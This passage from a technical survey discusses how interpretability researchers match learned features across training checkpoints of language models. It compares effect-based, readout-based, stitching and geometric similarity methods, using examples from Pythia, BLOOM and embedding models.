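| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The features that mattered early in training mostly responded to particular tokens, while those that mattered later mostly responded to grammatical categories. Many of the most important features were the same at the 4-billion-token and 286-billion-token checkpoints, but others mattered at only one of the two, even though accuracy had levelled off.

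In BLOOM, many early features responded to a single language, while later ones responded to the same construction in several languages. For number agreement, the ten most important features for each language overlapped more after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, especially between languages written in the Latin script. The features Hindi shared with the other languages were mostly for punctuation and brackets.

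Behaviour enters this method at several steps, but not at the one that matches features:

| Step | Evidence | Uses the model's outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing checkpoints | Accuracy on grammar tests and similarity of activations | Partly |
| Matching features | One shared code in the crosscoder | No |
| Choosing features to study | Ten largest indirect effects at each checkpoint | Yes |
| Scoring importance | RelIE | Yes |
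| Interpreting features | Texts that activate each feature most | No |

RelIE therefore cannot show that a crosscoder entry has merged an early feature with an unrelated later one if both features help with agreement.

A feature may also be present despite a low RelIE. At 4 billion tokens, the feature for prepositions had almost no effect on agreement, but the model may well have already represented prepositions without using them for this task. The feature's decoder norm would help to distinguish an absent feature from an unused one, since a high norm with a low RelIE would suggest that the feature was present but later layers did not yet rely on it.

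The formula also uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5 at both, the same as a feature that helps equally at both. The score also depends on the overall size of the effects at each checkpoint. Suppose a feature accounts for a tenth of all indirect effects at each of two checkpoints, but the effects are twice as large at the second. Its RelIE at the second checkpoint would be 0.67, although its relative importance has not changed. Dividing each effect by the checkpoint's total before comparing them would correct this.

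Finally, the scores apply only to the chosen task. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that some features recur across distinct tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Such a feature could lose its role in agreement but keep its role in other tasks, and its RelIE on agreement alone would wrongly suggest that it had disappeared.

### Substituting one feature for another

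A researcher can replace one feature with the other and see whether the network still works, instead of comparing the effects of removing each. If $a$ is the original contribution and $a'$ its replacement, the substitution changes the activation by $a' - a$ and the output by roughly $J(a' - a)$. The effects of the two removals also differ by roughly this amount, so for small changes a substitution test and Li's output test measure the same thing.

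The tests differ more when researchers score a substitution by the model's loss. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If a substitution moves probability from "cat" to "dog" when the correct token is "court", the loss stays the same, even though the output has changed.

A small increase in loss after substitution can also mean that the feature hardly mattered. Comparing the substitution with removing the feature entirely is more informative. If the loss is 3.00 originally, 3.10 without the feature and 3.02 with the replacement, the replacement undoes 80% of the increase caused by removal. If removal raises the loss by only 0.001, the same calculation mostly measures noise.

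*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses substitution to check matches between layers of a language model. It describes each feature by the hidden states on which it fires most strongly, weighted by how strongly it fires. To compare features from two layers, it takes the tokens that activate each feature and looks up those tokens' hidden states in one of the layers. The distance between the features is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of hidden states into the other. Two features can therefore be close even if they fire on different tokens, as long as the hidden states are similar. The paper reports more accurate matches than methods based on decoder vectors or on a language model's judgement.

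*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) also compares ways of linking features across layers, partly by how well they preserve the model's output. One method shared an encoder across layers, so that each feature had the same index in all of them. Sharing the encoder did not improve the correspondence between features or preserve the output any better. A shared index is therefore weak evidence that features have the same role, at least between layers.

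Neither study compares checkpoints. When a contribution from an earlier checkpoint is substituted into a later one, it may fail because the activation space has rotated, even if the feature has survived. That could be why the final Pythia models could not use the step-1,000 directions that Stecher and colleagues put back.

### Features with no measurable effect

Matching by effect works only for features whose removal changes the network's output. Otherwise, the denominator of the output error is zero and the error is undefined. Li set a minimum effect size for including a feature, but none of the sampled features fell below it.

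The simplest reason for a missing effect is that the feature does not fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested this on a toy model with known features. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 features matched to known ones had no effect because they never fired when the known feature was present. One of them had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its known feature, so matching by direction would have counted it as a success. Even in a good SAE, 2 of the 22 matches failed in this way, although both had cosine similarities above 0.9999.

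Features that do fire can also have small effects. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined 2,872 features whose decoder directions each pointed towards one token. All fired on their token at least once. Removing the feature lowered the token's score in 88% of cases, but changed it by more than 0.1 in only 70%.

The features may also lack the specific effect a researcher expects. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for features that control translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, 22 features appeared in all four search settings. Only one of the 22 behaved as expected, improving translation when strengthened and harming it when removed. Finding a feature repeatedly was therefore poor evidence that it played a causal role.

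Redundancy can hide a feature's effect completely. Suppose two features each have strength 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Tests that remove one feature at a time would therefore show no effect for either. If training later removed the cap, the same tests would show an effect for both features, although neither had changed.

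This is a serious limitation for tracking, because it dates a feature's origin to when the output begins to depend on it. It also affects backdoors, since the features for two different backdoors would both have no effect on text without the triggers and would be indistinguishable there.

### Different features with the same effect

The opposite problem is that several features can have the same effect. A search for Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature by its effect on the token "s" might instead find a feature that detects when a noun should be plural. Comparing effects token by token separates the two, but only because they fire in different places, so the effect on the output adds nothing to the firing pattern.

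Two features that fire together are harder to separate by effect. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that features can have identical effects even when their directions are at right angles. Suppose the later layers add the two entries of an activation to produce a score, and two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) always fire together at strength 1. Removing either feature lowers the score by 1, so matching by effect cannot distinguish them.

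If the later layers subtract the second entry from the first at the next checkpoint, removing the first feature still lowers the score by 1, but removing the second now raises it by 1. Matching by effect therefore counts one feature at the earlier checkpoint and two at the later one, even though the layer has the same two features in the same entries at both.

Training dictionaries to preserve behaviour does not remove this ambiguity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes SAEs trained to preserve the model's outputs instead of its activations. These SAEs devote fewer features than ordinary SAEs to directions along which activations vary greatly but which barely affect the output. But when their training uses only the outputs, the features depend heavily on the dictionary's seed, and the reconstructed activations produce the same outputs through different computations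 in the later layers. Many sets of internal features are compatible with the same behaviour, so we cannot single one out from outputs alone.

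## When behaviour and internal features change separately

A network's outputs and internal features often don't change together. A model can represent something before its outputs show it, and the computation behind an answer can change while the answer stays the same. Researchers often use outputs to date what a network has learned, which can give the wrong date. For example, a language model that starts to choose the right verb form around step 1,000 may have represented grammatical number earlier.

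### Number in the hidden state before the right verb

A language model's outputs pass through the readout, which is still changing during training. *Learning to Read Out* examines how this affects dating. The score, or logit, of token $v$ is $\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_v$ is the token's row in the readout. If $h'$ and $w'_v$ are the values at a later checkpoint, the score changes by

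$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h \cdot (w'_v - w_v) + (h' - h) \cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

The change in a network's output between checkpoints is the sum of three terms, and only this sum can be measured from the outputs. One term comes from the change in the hidden state, one from the change in the readout, and one from both changing together.

Suppose a model has to choose between "are" and "is", and let $w$ be the difference between the two tokens' rows, so that a positive score favours "are". Plural subjects give the hidden state (1, 1), singular subjects give (1, −1), and $w$ is (−0.5, 0). The score is −0.5 for both, so the model always chooses "is", even though the second entry of the hidden state separates the two cases. Later in training, $w$ is (0, 1) and the hidden state for plurals has grown to (1, 2). The score for plurals is now 2, an increase of 2.5. The readout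 term contributes 1.5 of this increase, the joint term contributes 1, and the hidden-state term contributes 0.

In the paper, information is "available" if a linear probe can decode it from the hidden state, and "natively expressed" if the model's own readout scores the correct answer highest. To separate the two, the paper uses a readout swap, which applies another checkpoint's readout to the same hidden state. In the example, the old plural state has a score of 1 under the new readout, so the swap alone corrects the answer.

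Real Pythia models start out much like this one. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that at steps 256 and 512 the models always preferred singular verbs, whatever the subject. *Learning to Read Out* reports the following accuracies for choices between two answers, where chance is 0.50. The "best other readout" is the most accurate one from any other checkpoint except the last.

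| Model and sentence | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

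In the first three rows, the probe is nearly perfect while the model's outputs are still at or below chance. Each probe was tested on nouns outside its training set, so its accuracy does not come from memorising which words are plural. In the last row, which covers reflexive pronouns, the probe and the outputs improved together, so the probe does not always improve first.

The lead was short for the simple sentences, where expression had already risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in the comparison. It lasted much longer for sentences with relative clauses, such as the one about the author. Even the finished 6.9B model chose the right verb in only 75% of these, although a probe could identify the subject's number in all of them.

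The gap at step 512 may partly reflect how the paper scores expression. Accuracy counts only whether a score is positive, and the readout, unlike a probe, cannot correct for a constant bias. If the scores were −1 for plurals and −3 for singulars, the model would always choose "is" and have an accuracy of 0.50, but its output probabilities would already depend on number. Comparing the sizes of the scores would distinguish a biased output from one that does not depend on number.

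A slow readout also cannot fully explain the gap, because none of the other intermediate readouts did better than chance on these hidden states. The hidden states separated singular from plural along a direction that none of these readouts relied on to distinguish the two verb forms.

Next-token prediction gives the clearest evidence that the readout lags. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, applying Pythia-1B's step-1,000 readout to earlier hidden states lowered the loss by 1.50 nats for step 256 and 0.15 for step 512. The lag was small in English, which dominated Pythia's training data but made up only 2.3% of this text. On the English portion, the best readout lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats for step 256 and 0.06 for step 512.

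Replacing the step-1,000 readout with the final one gives a more ambiguous result. With the step-1,000 hidden states, the swap raised accuracy on simple agreement from 0.800 to 0.925, but rotating the final readout to align it as closely as possible with the step-1,000 readout lowered accuracy to 0.566. A rotation preserves how the readout's rows are arranged relative to each other, so the improvement must depend on the orientation of the whole readout relative to the hidden states.

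### A dictionary of readout weights

To follow the readout itself, the paper introduces parameter-trajectory crosscoding. An activation crosscoder learns from the activations that a text produces, whereas this version learns from the readout's rows and needs no text. If $x_v^{(t)}$ is the row of token $v$ at checkpoint $t$, after centring and scaling, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}_v^{(t)} = \sum_f a_{v,f}^{(t)}\, D_f^{(t)} + b^{(t)}$$

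As in the crosscoder of Ge and colleagues, all checkpoints share one code, but each has its own decoder directions $D_f^{(t)}$. The coefficient $a_{v,f}^{(t)}$ is the token's code for feature $f$, or zero if the feature is below its threshold at that checkpoint. A feature therefore describes a group of tokens whose rows share a component, so the scores of all these tokens change together when the hidden state moves along the feature's direction. Across four models, the dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance in the rows.

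Matching is easier here than in a hidden layer because the vocabulary never changes, so the row for "keys" at step 0 is still the row for "keys" at the end of training. Although the method uses only weights, their rows are already labelled with output tokens, unlike hidden features.

To find when the readout changes most, the paper measures six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including how far the decoder directions turn and how much their lengths change. It combines them with a geometric mean, which is high only when all six are high. In Pythia, this score peaks between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of training. To test whether the peak could be a coincidence, the paper shifts the six measures in time independently. Peaks this pronounced were rare in the shifted data for all three Pythia models ($p$ = 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04). OLMo-2-7B, a model from a different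 family, had a peak at 1% to 3% of training, but it was not clearly above chance ($p$ = 0.12).

The readout's rows also become organised by meaning around this time. For 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, the paper trained probes to tell from a token's row whether the token belonged to the category. In Pythia-160M, median accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.87 over training, and for 33 of the categories it rose most between steps 128 and 1,000. This test does not use the crosscoder, so it is independent evidence of an early reorganisation.

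The measured trajectories of individual features over training are less reliable. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed, but excluding the checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02%.

Ge et al. and Stecher et al. date many hidden features to around step 1,000, a period that overlaps with the early window. Their methods use hidden activations, so a late readout cannot directly explain these dates. It can affect dates based on outputs, such as the step at which removing a feature first changes a prediction.

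### Changing only the readout's learning rate

The evidence so far shows that the readout and the outputs change at similar times, but not that one causes the other. To test for causation, the paper compares small models with 31 million parameters, trained on the same data from the same starting weights, with only the readout's learning rate changed. The typical readout feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. Halving the learning-rate warmup period did not change the peak at the normal rate.

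A faster readout also expressed available information sooner. The gap between a probe and the model's outputs closed by step 2,048 with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 in the other runs. At step 128, the validation loss of the fastest run was 1.20 nats below that of the normal run, but by the end all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. A researcher who compared only the runs' outputs early in training could have mistaken a faster readout for a better model.

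These runs show that the readout's learning rate can shift when behaviour changes during training. The size of this effect in bigger models is unknown. There was only one run for each setting, and the readout held 42% of the weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. The probe also measured how common the next token was rather than grammar. Because the hidden layers learn through the readout, changing its learning rate also changed them.

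### Hidden progress in grokking

Grokking is an earlier and better-known example of progress that does not show in a network's outputs. A small network learning a task such as modular addition first memorises its training examples, then much later suddenly starts to solve new ones. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm of a finished network, which represents numbers using waves of a few key frequencies. They then measured the loss at earlier checkpoints, once with those frequencies removed and once with only those frequencies kept. Both measures showed the algorithm forming gradually, well before accuracy on new examples jumped.

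Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only after they had the final circuit, because they did not know before then which frequencies to look for. The measures are also behavioural, because each is a loss under an intervention. Grokking therefore shows that ordinary accuracy can miss internal progress, but it does not show that a researcher can identify that progress without using outputs. Measures defined from the final circuit will also tend to miss a mechanism that was important early in training and later disappeared.

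### Stable answers from changing heads

Mechanisms do disappear in this way, and the best evidence comes from attention heads, which copy information between token positions in a transformer. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows the heads behind several tasks in Pythia. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use this to suppress attention to "John", and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name.

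In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, while the model continued to do the task. To test whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues found the heads with each role at every checkpoint, then measured how much of the relevant effect came from them. The shares were generally above 50% and stayed stable even when individual heads changed roles. The algorithm therefore persisted at the level of roles. This is partly a behavioural result, because a head counted only if removing it harmed performance. Some scores for a head's role are also computed through the readout, so they can change when the readout does, as *Learning to Read Out* points out.

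Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern for verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. They first replaced a component's activation with an average, and counted the component as necessary to the extent that this removed the model's preference for the right verb. They also gave the component its activation from "The keys to the cabinet" while the model processed "The key to the cabinet", and counted it as sufficient to the extent that this switched the preference from "is" to "are".

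All eleven models had learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000. After that, Pythia-1B's accuracy changed little, falling from 99.0% to 94.8%, but the circuit it used changed substantially. At first, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

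The neurons that process the subject were more stable. At step 18,000, 21 neurons were enough to account for half of the effect in Pythia-1B. All 21 were already among the 42 that accounted for half of it at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the set at the end of training. Over the same period, many agreement neurons switched from working through a layer 15 head to working through the layer 13 head. So whether "the agreement mechanism" persisted depends on whether a researcher looks at the answers, the neurons or the connections between them.

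Internal changes seem to be common even when behaviour stays nearly the same. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compared neighbouring checkpoints that differed in accuracy by less than two percentage points, across ten Pythia-160M runs. The smallest set of heads found to be sufficient for the task changed size in 106 of 161 comparisons. In 33 of these, the change is certain, because a single head was enough at one checkpoint and no single head was enough at the other. The other 73 depend on a search that may have missed smaller sets. A head's effect on a task can also reverse. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), two heads that had helped early in training harmed performance by step 32,000, so removing either one improved it.

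*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) shows that a search backwards from the finished model can miss heads that drop out during training. Xu looked for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, in three models with about a billion active parameters. Two-thirds of the final heads were recognisable within the first 2% of training. But when Xu searched each checkpoint independently, only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set were in both. The final circuits contained only three or four heads, so these fractions are rough. In one model, no early head dropped out, and the low overlap came entirely from heads that joined later.

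Xu then removed heads that had lost the induction pattern. Some had started to attend to the first token regardless of the text, and these no longer mattered for induction. Others had switched to finding the previous occurrence of the current token, which is an earlier step of the same computation. These still mattered, and removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. A criterion based only on attention patterns would have counted both kinds of head as gone.

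### One function with many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically how far function and representation can come apart. They study a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, so the hidden activation is $h = W_1 x$ and the output is $W_2 h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x$$

The output is the same, but the hidden activation is now $Qh$. If $Q$ is a rotation, the similarities between inputs also stay the same. Otherwise they can change a lot.

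Suppose a network adds two numbers, with hidden layer $h = (x_1, x_2)$ and output weights $W_2 = (1, 1)$. The hidden vector for the input (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with those for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Doubling the first hidden entry, halving the second, and changing $W_2$ to (0.5, 2) leaves the network's output unchanged, but the two cosines become 0.97 and 0.24. Conversely, keeping the original hidden layer and changing $W_2$ to (1, −1) makes the network subtract, so the same representation supports a different function.

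Braun and colleagues chose weights for a linear network that solved a classification task perfectly while its hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant. They did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, without changing its predicted labels on the training images. When they let the linear network's weights drift among equally good solutions, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon became inaccurate, although the network's outputs never changed.

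This does not mean that training produces arbitrary representations. The analysis covers all the solutions that exist, not the ones that gradient descent tends to find, and the digit network had an orderly representation before Braun and colleagues altered it. They also proved that one practical demand does restrict the representation. If the weights are noisy, the expected loss depends on

$$\|W_1 X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$$

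where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. For the adding network and the three inputs above, this sum is 6 before the change and 12.75 after it, so noise harms the distorted version more. In the linear case, the solutions with the smallest sum all have the same similarities between inputs. Neither accuracy on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs has this effect.

The result means that stable outputs across checkpoints do not prove that the representation stayed the same, although pressure towards small weights may in practice keep it from changing much.

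### Misleading results from model stitching

Model stitching tries to test directly whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher takes the early layers of one network, $f$, and the later layers of another, $g$, and trains a simple map $T$ between them:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; f_{\text{early}}(x) \;\rightarrow\; T \;\rightarrow\; g_{\text{late}}$$

Both networks stay frozen. If the combination performs well, the usual conclusion is that their representations are similar.

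Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that this conclusion is unreliable. They successfully stitched together networks that had very different biases or were trained on different tasks and kinds of data. Even clustered random noise worked as an input to the later layers.

Noise can pass if it forms ten tight clusters, one for each digit, with centres in general position. An affine map can then send the centres to any ten points, including the average activations that $g$ produces for the ten digits. The later layers output the right digits, although the noise contains no information about shape. Success shows that the answer can be recovered from the first representation, which is much weaker than showing that the two networks represent the input alike. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) notes the related problem that a successful map can ignore natural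 variation in the second network's activations.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter stitching test. For each training image, they start from random noise and construct a second input that the early layers of $f$ represent in almost the same way as the image. They train $T$ on these inputs so that the stitched network imitates $g$, then test it on ordinary images. If $g$ ignores the same differences as $f$, the stitched network matches $g$ about as well as it does after normal training. If $g$ depends on something that $f$ discards, $T$ learns the wrong targets and agreement drops. Under this test, image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes looked less similar to ordinary ones than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

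A readout swap stitches two checkpoints together at the last layer without training a map between them. The swap can fail only because the representation space has rotated, but if it succeeds, the success cannot come from a map that learned the task. Stitching the checkpoints with a map trained on the correct answers would provide little information beyond what a linear probe gives.

### What a behavioural anchor can establish

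Probes can find information that the network never uses, which Tigges and colleagues give as a reason to prefer circuits to probes. In *Learning to Read Out*, a probe on the untrained 6.9B model already had an accuracy of 0.92 on the task about John and Mary and at least 0.86 on comparing numbers. A later gap between probe and output on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of learning. The agreement probes started close to chance, so training created the information they found, but that alone does not show that the model used it at step 512.

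Interventions can show that a model uses information in its hidden states. At step 1,000, the paper removed eight directions associated with agreement from Pythia-1B's hidden states, which took away at most 1% of their length. The model's accuracy under its own readout fell from 0.781 to 0.500, so its outputs depended on those directions by then. For step 512, the evidence shows only that the information was present.

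Taken together, these methods give three different dates for agreement in Pythia-1B:

| Event | Evidence | Reached by step |
|---|---|---|
| The final hidden state separates singular from plural subjects | Linear probe | 512 |
| The outputs favour the right verb for both | Behaviour | 2,000 |
| The head that leads in the finished model becomes the most important | Interventions on heads | 18,000 |

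The first of these dates can be no later than the behavioural date, because the outputs are computed from the hidden state and can't depend on the subject's number unless the hidden state contains it. Behaviour can therefore show that a model has learned something by a certain step, but it can't rule out that the model learned it earlier. The behavioural date doesn't limit the third date, because the model already answered correctly using other heads.

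Similarly, an intervention can show that a component contributes to a particular answer at a particular checkpoint, but not that two components at different checkpoints are the same. The early layer 15 heads and the later layer 13 head both carried the subject's number to the verb, so a search for the component with that effect would treat them as a single head that lasted throughout training. Yao and colleagues could tell that the layer 13 head had taken over from the layer 15 heads because every head has a fixed position in the network, which identifies it independently of behaviour.

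## Matching by geometry, and the limits of identifiability

Matching by geometry identifies a learned feature by its position relative to other features, since it has no fixed position in the network as an attention head does. Two features count as the same if they have the same relations, such as angles or distances, to all the other features in their layer. Each feature's identity then depends on the identities of the others, so a researcher has to match the two spaces as wholes. This approach is appealing because rotating the activation space, which makes matching by direction fail, leaves every angle and distance unchanged.

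### Three ways to compare layers

Most geometric measures compare relations between inputs, not between features. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put a layer's activations in a matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. A second matrix $Y$ contains another network's activations on the same inputs. The product $XX^{\top}$ is a representational similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of every pair of inputs. Multiplying the two networks' similarity matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives

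$$\sum_{i,j} (XX^{\top})_{ij}\,(YY^{\top})_{ij} = \|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) divides this total by the sizes of the two similarity matrices, so that it lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Procrustes alignment instead looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings one set of activations closest to the other, and measures the distance that remains. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, give the formula

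$$\min_{Q}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^{\top}Y\|_*}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This distance depends on the overall scale of the activations. A variant that measures the remaining angle does not, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains.

The third measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds the weighted sums of $X$'s columns that correlate best with weighted sums of $Y$'s columns, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either set of columns doesn't change the result, even if the map stretches some directions more than others.

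Suppose four tokens have the activations (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), which form a square. The measures respond to three changes as follows:

| Change between checkpoints | CCA | CKA | Procrustes distance | Procrustes angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square turns by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| The square doubles in size | 1 | 1 | 2.83 | 0° |
| Only the first entries double | 1 | 0.86 | 2 | 18° |

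An older form of representational similarity analysis compares inputs by correlating their activation vectors instead of taking dot products. Klabunde and colleagues note that rotating the activations can change the result. This happens because correlation subtracts the average of each vector's entries, which depends on the axes.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotation and overall scale but not other linear maps. One reason is that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a linear map can generally turn its activations into any others, so a measure that ignores such maps gives every network the same score. CCA ignores them, so it would be useless with 500 tokens and the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M. The other reason is that directions of large variation tend to be similar across networks trained from different seeds, and CCA gives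 them no more weight than directions of small variation. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common network component, applies an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour.

The choice of similarity measure determines what counts as a change between checkpoints. In Dingeto's experiments, old probes recovered fully only with a map that could stretch the space as well as rotate it. CKA would count that stretching as a change in the representation, but CCA would not.

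### Why a score does not pair features

CKA gives one number for a whole layer. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, each with its own axis, and training replaces one of them with something unrelated. CKA falls only from 1 to 0.99, and the score doesn't show which feature changed. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) describes a pointwise version that gives a separate score for each input. Those scores can show which inputs' representations changed, but not which features changed.

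Procrustes alignment is more useful because it also yields the map $Q$, which a researcher can use to undo a rotation before matching features by direction, but it does not pair the features.

To compute any of these measures, we must also know which row of $X$ corresponds to which row of $Y$, so the measures are anchored to shared inputs, though not to the network's outputs.

### Matching without paired inputs

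Gromov–Wasserstein matching removes even this anchor. It starts with two lists of distances, $D$ for the points in one space and $D'$ for those in the other, and looks for the pairing that makes the lists agree best. In its simplest, one-to-one form, it looks for the pairing $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\left(D_{ij} - D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

If points 1 and 2 are close in the first space, their partners should be close in the second. The full method can also share a point among several partners. It would pair features if the points were decoder directions, but the following studies applied it to inputs.

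*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) used it to compare the layers of language models on 256 passages. Pairs of layers that were close by this measure tended to have a high CKA, although only CKA used information about which passage was which. This agreement between the two scores doesn't show that the method paired the passages correctly.

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) did check the pairs. It matched people's colour-similarity judgements with GPT-4's, without using the colours' names. The search often stopped at poor solutions, but the solutions with the lowest distance tended to match the most colours correctly. The search is slow for large sets of points. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) trains a pair of networks to speed it up, so that new samples need only a single, simpler matching step.

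The most ambitious result comes from Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They translated text embeddings from one model's space to another's. Their method, vec2vec, never sees the same text embedded by both models. For each pair of models, they trained it on two separate sets of a million short texts, with four goals:

- Translated embeddings should be indistinguishable from real ones, as judged by a second network that learns to tell them apart.
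- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model's space should be unchanged.
- So should one that is translated to the other model's space and back again.
- The dot products between embeddings should stay the same after translation.

To test a translation, Jha and colleagues ranked 8,192 candidate embeddings by their similarity to it. Guessing would give the correct one an average rank of about 4,096. The table compares vec2vec with Gromov–Wasserstein matching for several pairs of embedding models:

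| Translation | Correct embedding ranked first | Average rank, vec2vec | Average rank, Gromov–Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 1.2 | 2,774 |
| GTE to GTR | 91% | 2.6 | 3,064 |
| E5 to GTR | 82% | 2.6 | 3,877 |
| CLIP to Granite | 72% | 4.5 | 4,053 |
| GTR to CLIP | 13% | 711 | 4,097 |

Gromov–Wasserstein matching did little better than guessing, even though having the correct candidates to choose from made its task easier. Vec2vec did very well between text models but was less reliable with CLIP, which was trained partly on images. When the models shared the BERT architecture, the untranslated embeddings already identified the right candidate at least 99% of the time.

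The method needs a lot of data. For GTE to GTR, accuracy was 1% with 10,000 GTE embeddings and 81% with 50,000. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A researcher with no paired data would need another way to choose the best run.

Both training sets also came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia text, so the method relied on similar distributions of inputs, though not on matching inputs. On medical records, which are unlike the training data, accuracy for E5 to GTR dropped from 82% to 1%.

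Vec2vec translates whole embeddings, not features. Because the translation is nonlinear, a feature's direction may translate differently depending on what else is in the text. A linear translation, the approach named in the title of the follow-up *mini-vec2vec* (2025), would send each direction to a single direction. Researchers can run the same text through both checkpoints, so they do not need unpaired matching in practice. Unpaired matching is of theoretical importance because it shows that a representation's internal geometry can be distinctive enough to match it without shared inputs or outputs.

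### Four concepts at the corners of a square

Geometry can only match concepts that differ in their relations to the others. Suppose four concepts A, B, C and D lie at the corners of a square, in that order. Eight of the 24 ways to assign the labels to the corners keep every distance the same, namely the square's four rotations and four reflections. If the later checkpoint has the same square without labels, no method that uses only distances can choose between these eight. In the three-feature toy dictionary, distances can't rule out any of the six possible labellings, because the features are all 120 degrees apart.

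A fifth concept can remove the ambiguity, depending on where it lies. With A at (1, 1), B at (−1, 1), C at (−1, −1) and D at (1, −1), the possibilities are:

| Position of the fifth concept | Distances to A, B, C and D | Labellings that keep every distance |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, (0, 0) | 1.41, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41 | 8 |
| On a diagonal, (2, 2) | 1.41, 3.16, 4.24, 3.16 | 2 |
| Irregular, (2, 0.5) | 1.12, 3.04, 3.35, 1.80 | 1 |

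In the last row, the fifth concept is a different distance from each corner, so its position determines all the labels. A real dictionary has thousands of features in irregular positions, so an exact symmetry of the whole dictionary is unlikely.

Near-symmetries are a more realistic problem. If the fifth concept is at (0.1, 0.05), its distances to the corners are 1.31, 1.45, 1.52 and 1.38. Only one labelling fits exactly, but the most similar distances differ by about 0.07, so if training changes each distance by 0.1, a wrong labelling may fit best. Cao and colleagues prove a related result for their method, which matches features one at a time. The method finds the right partner for a feature if the best candidate's lead over the next is large enough compared with the errors in the estimated distances.

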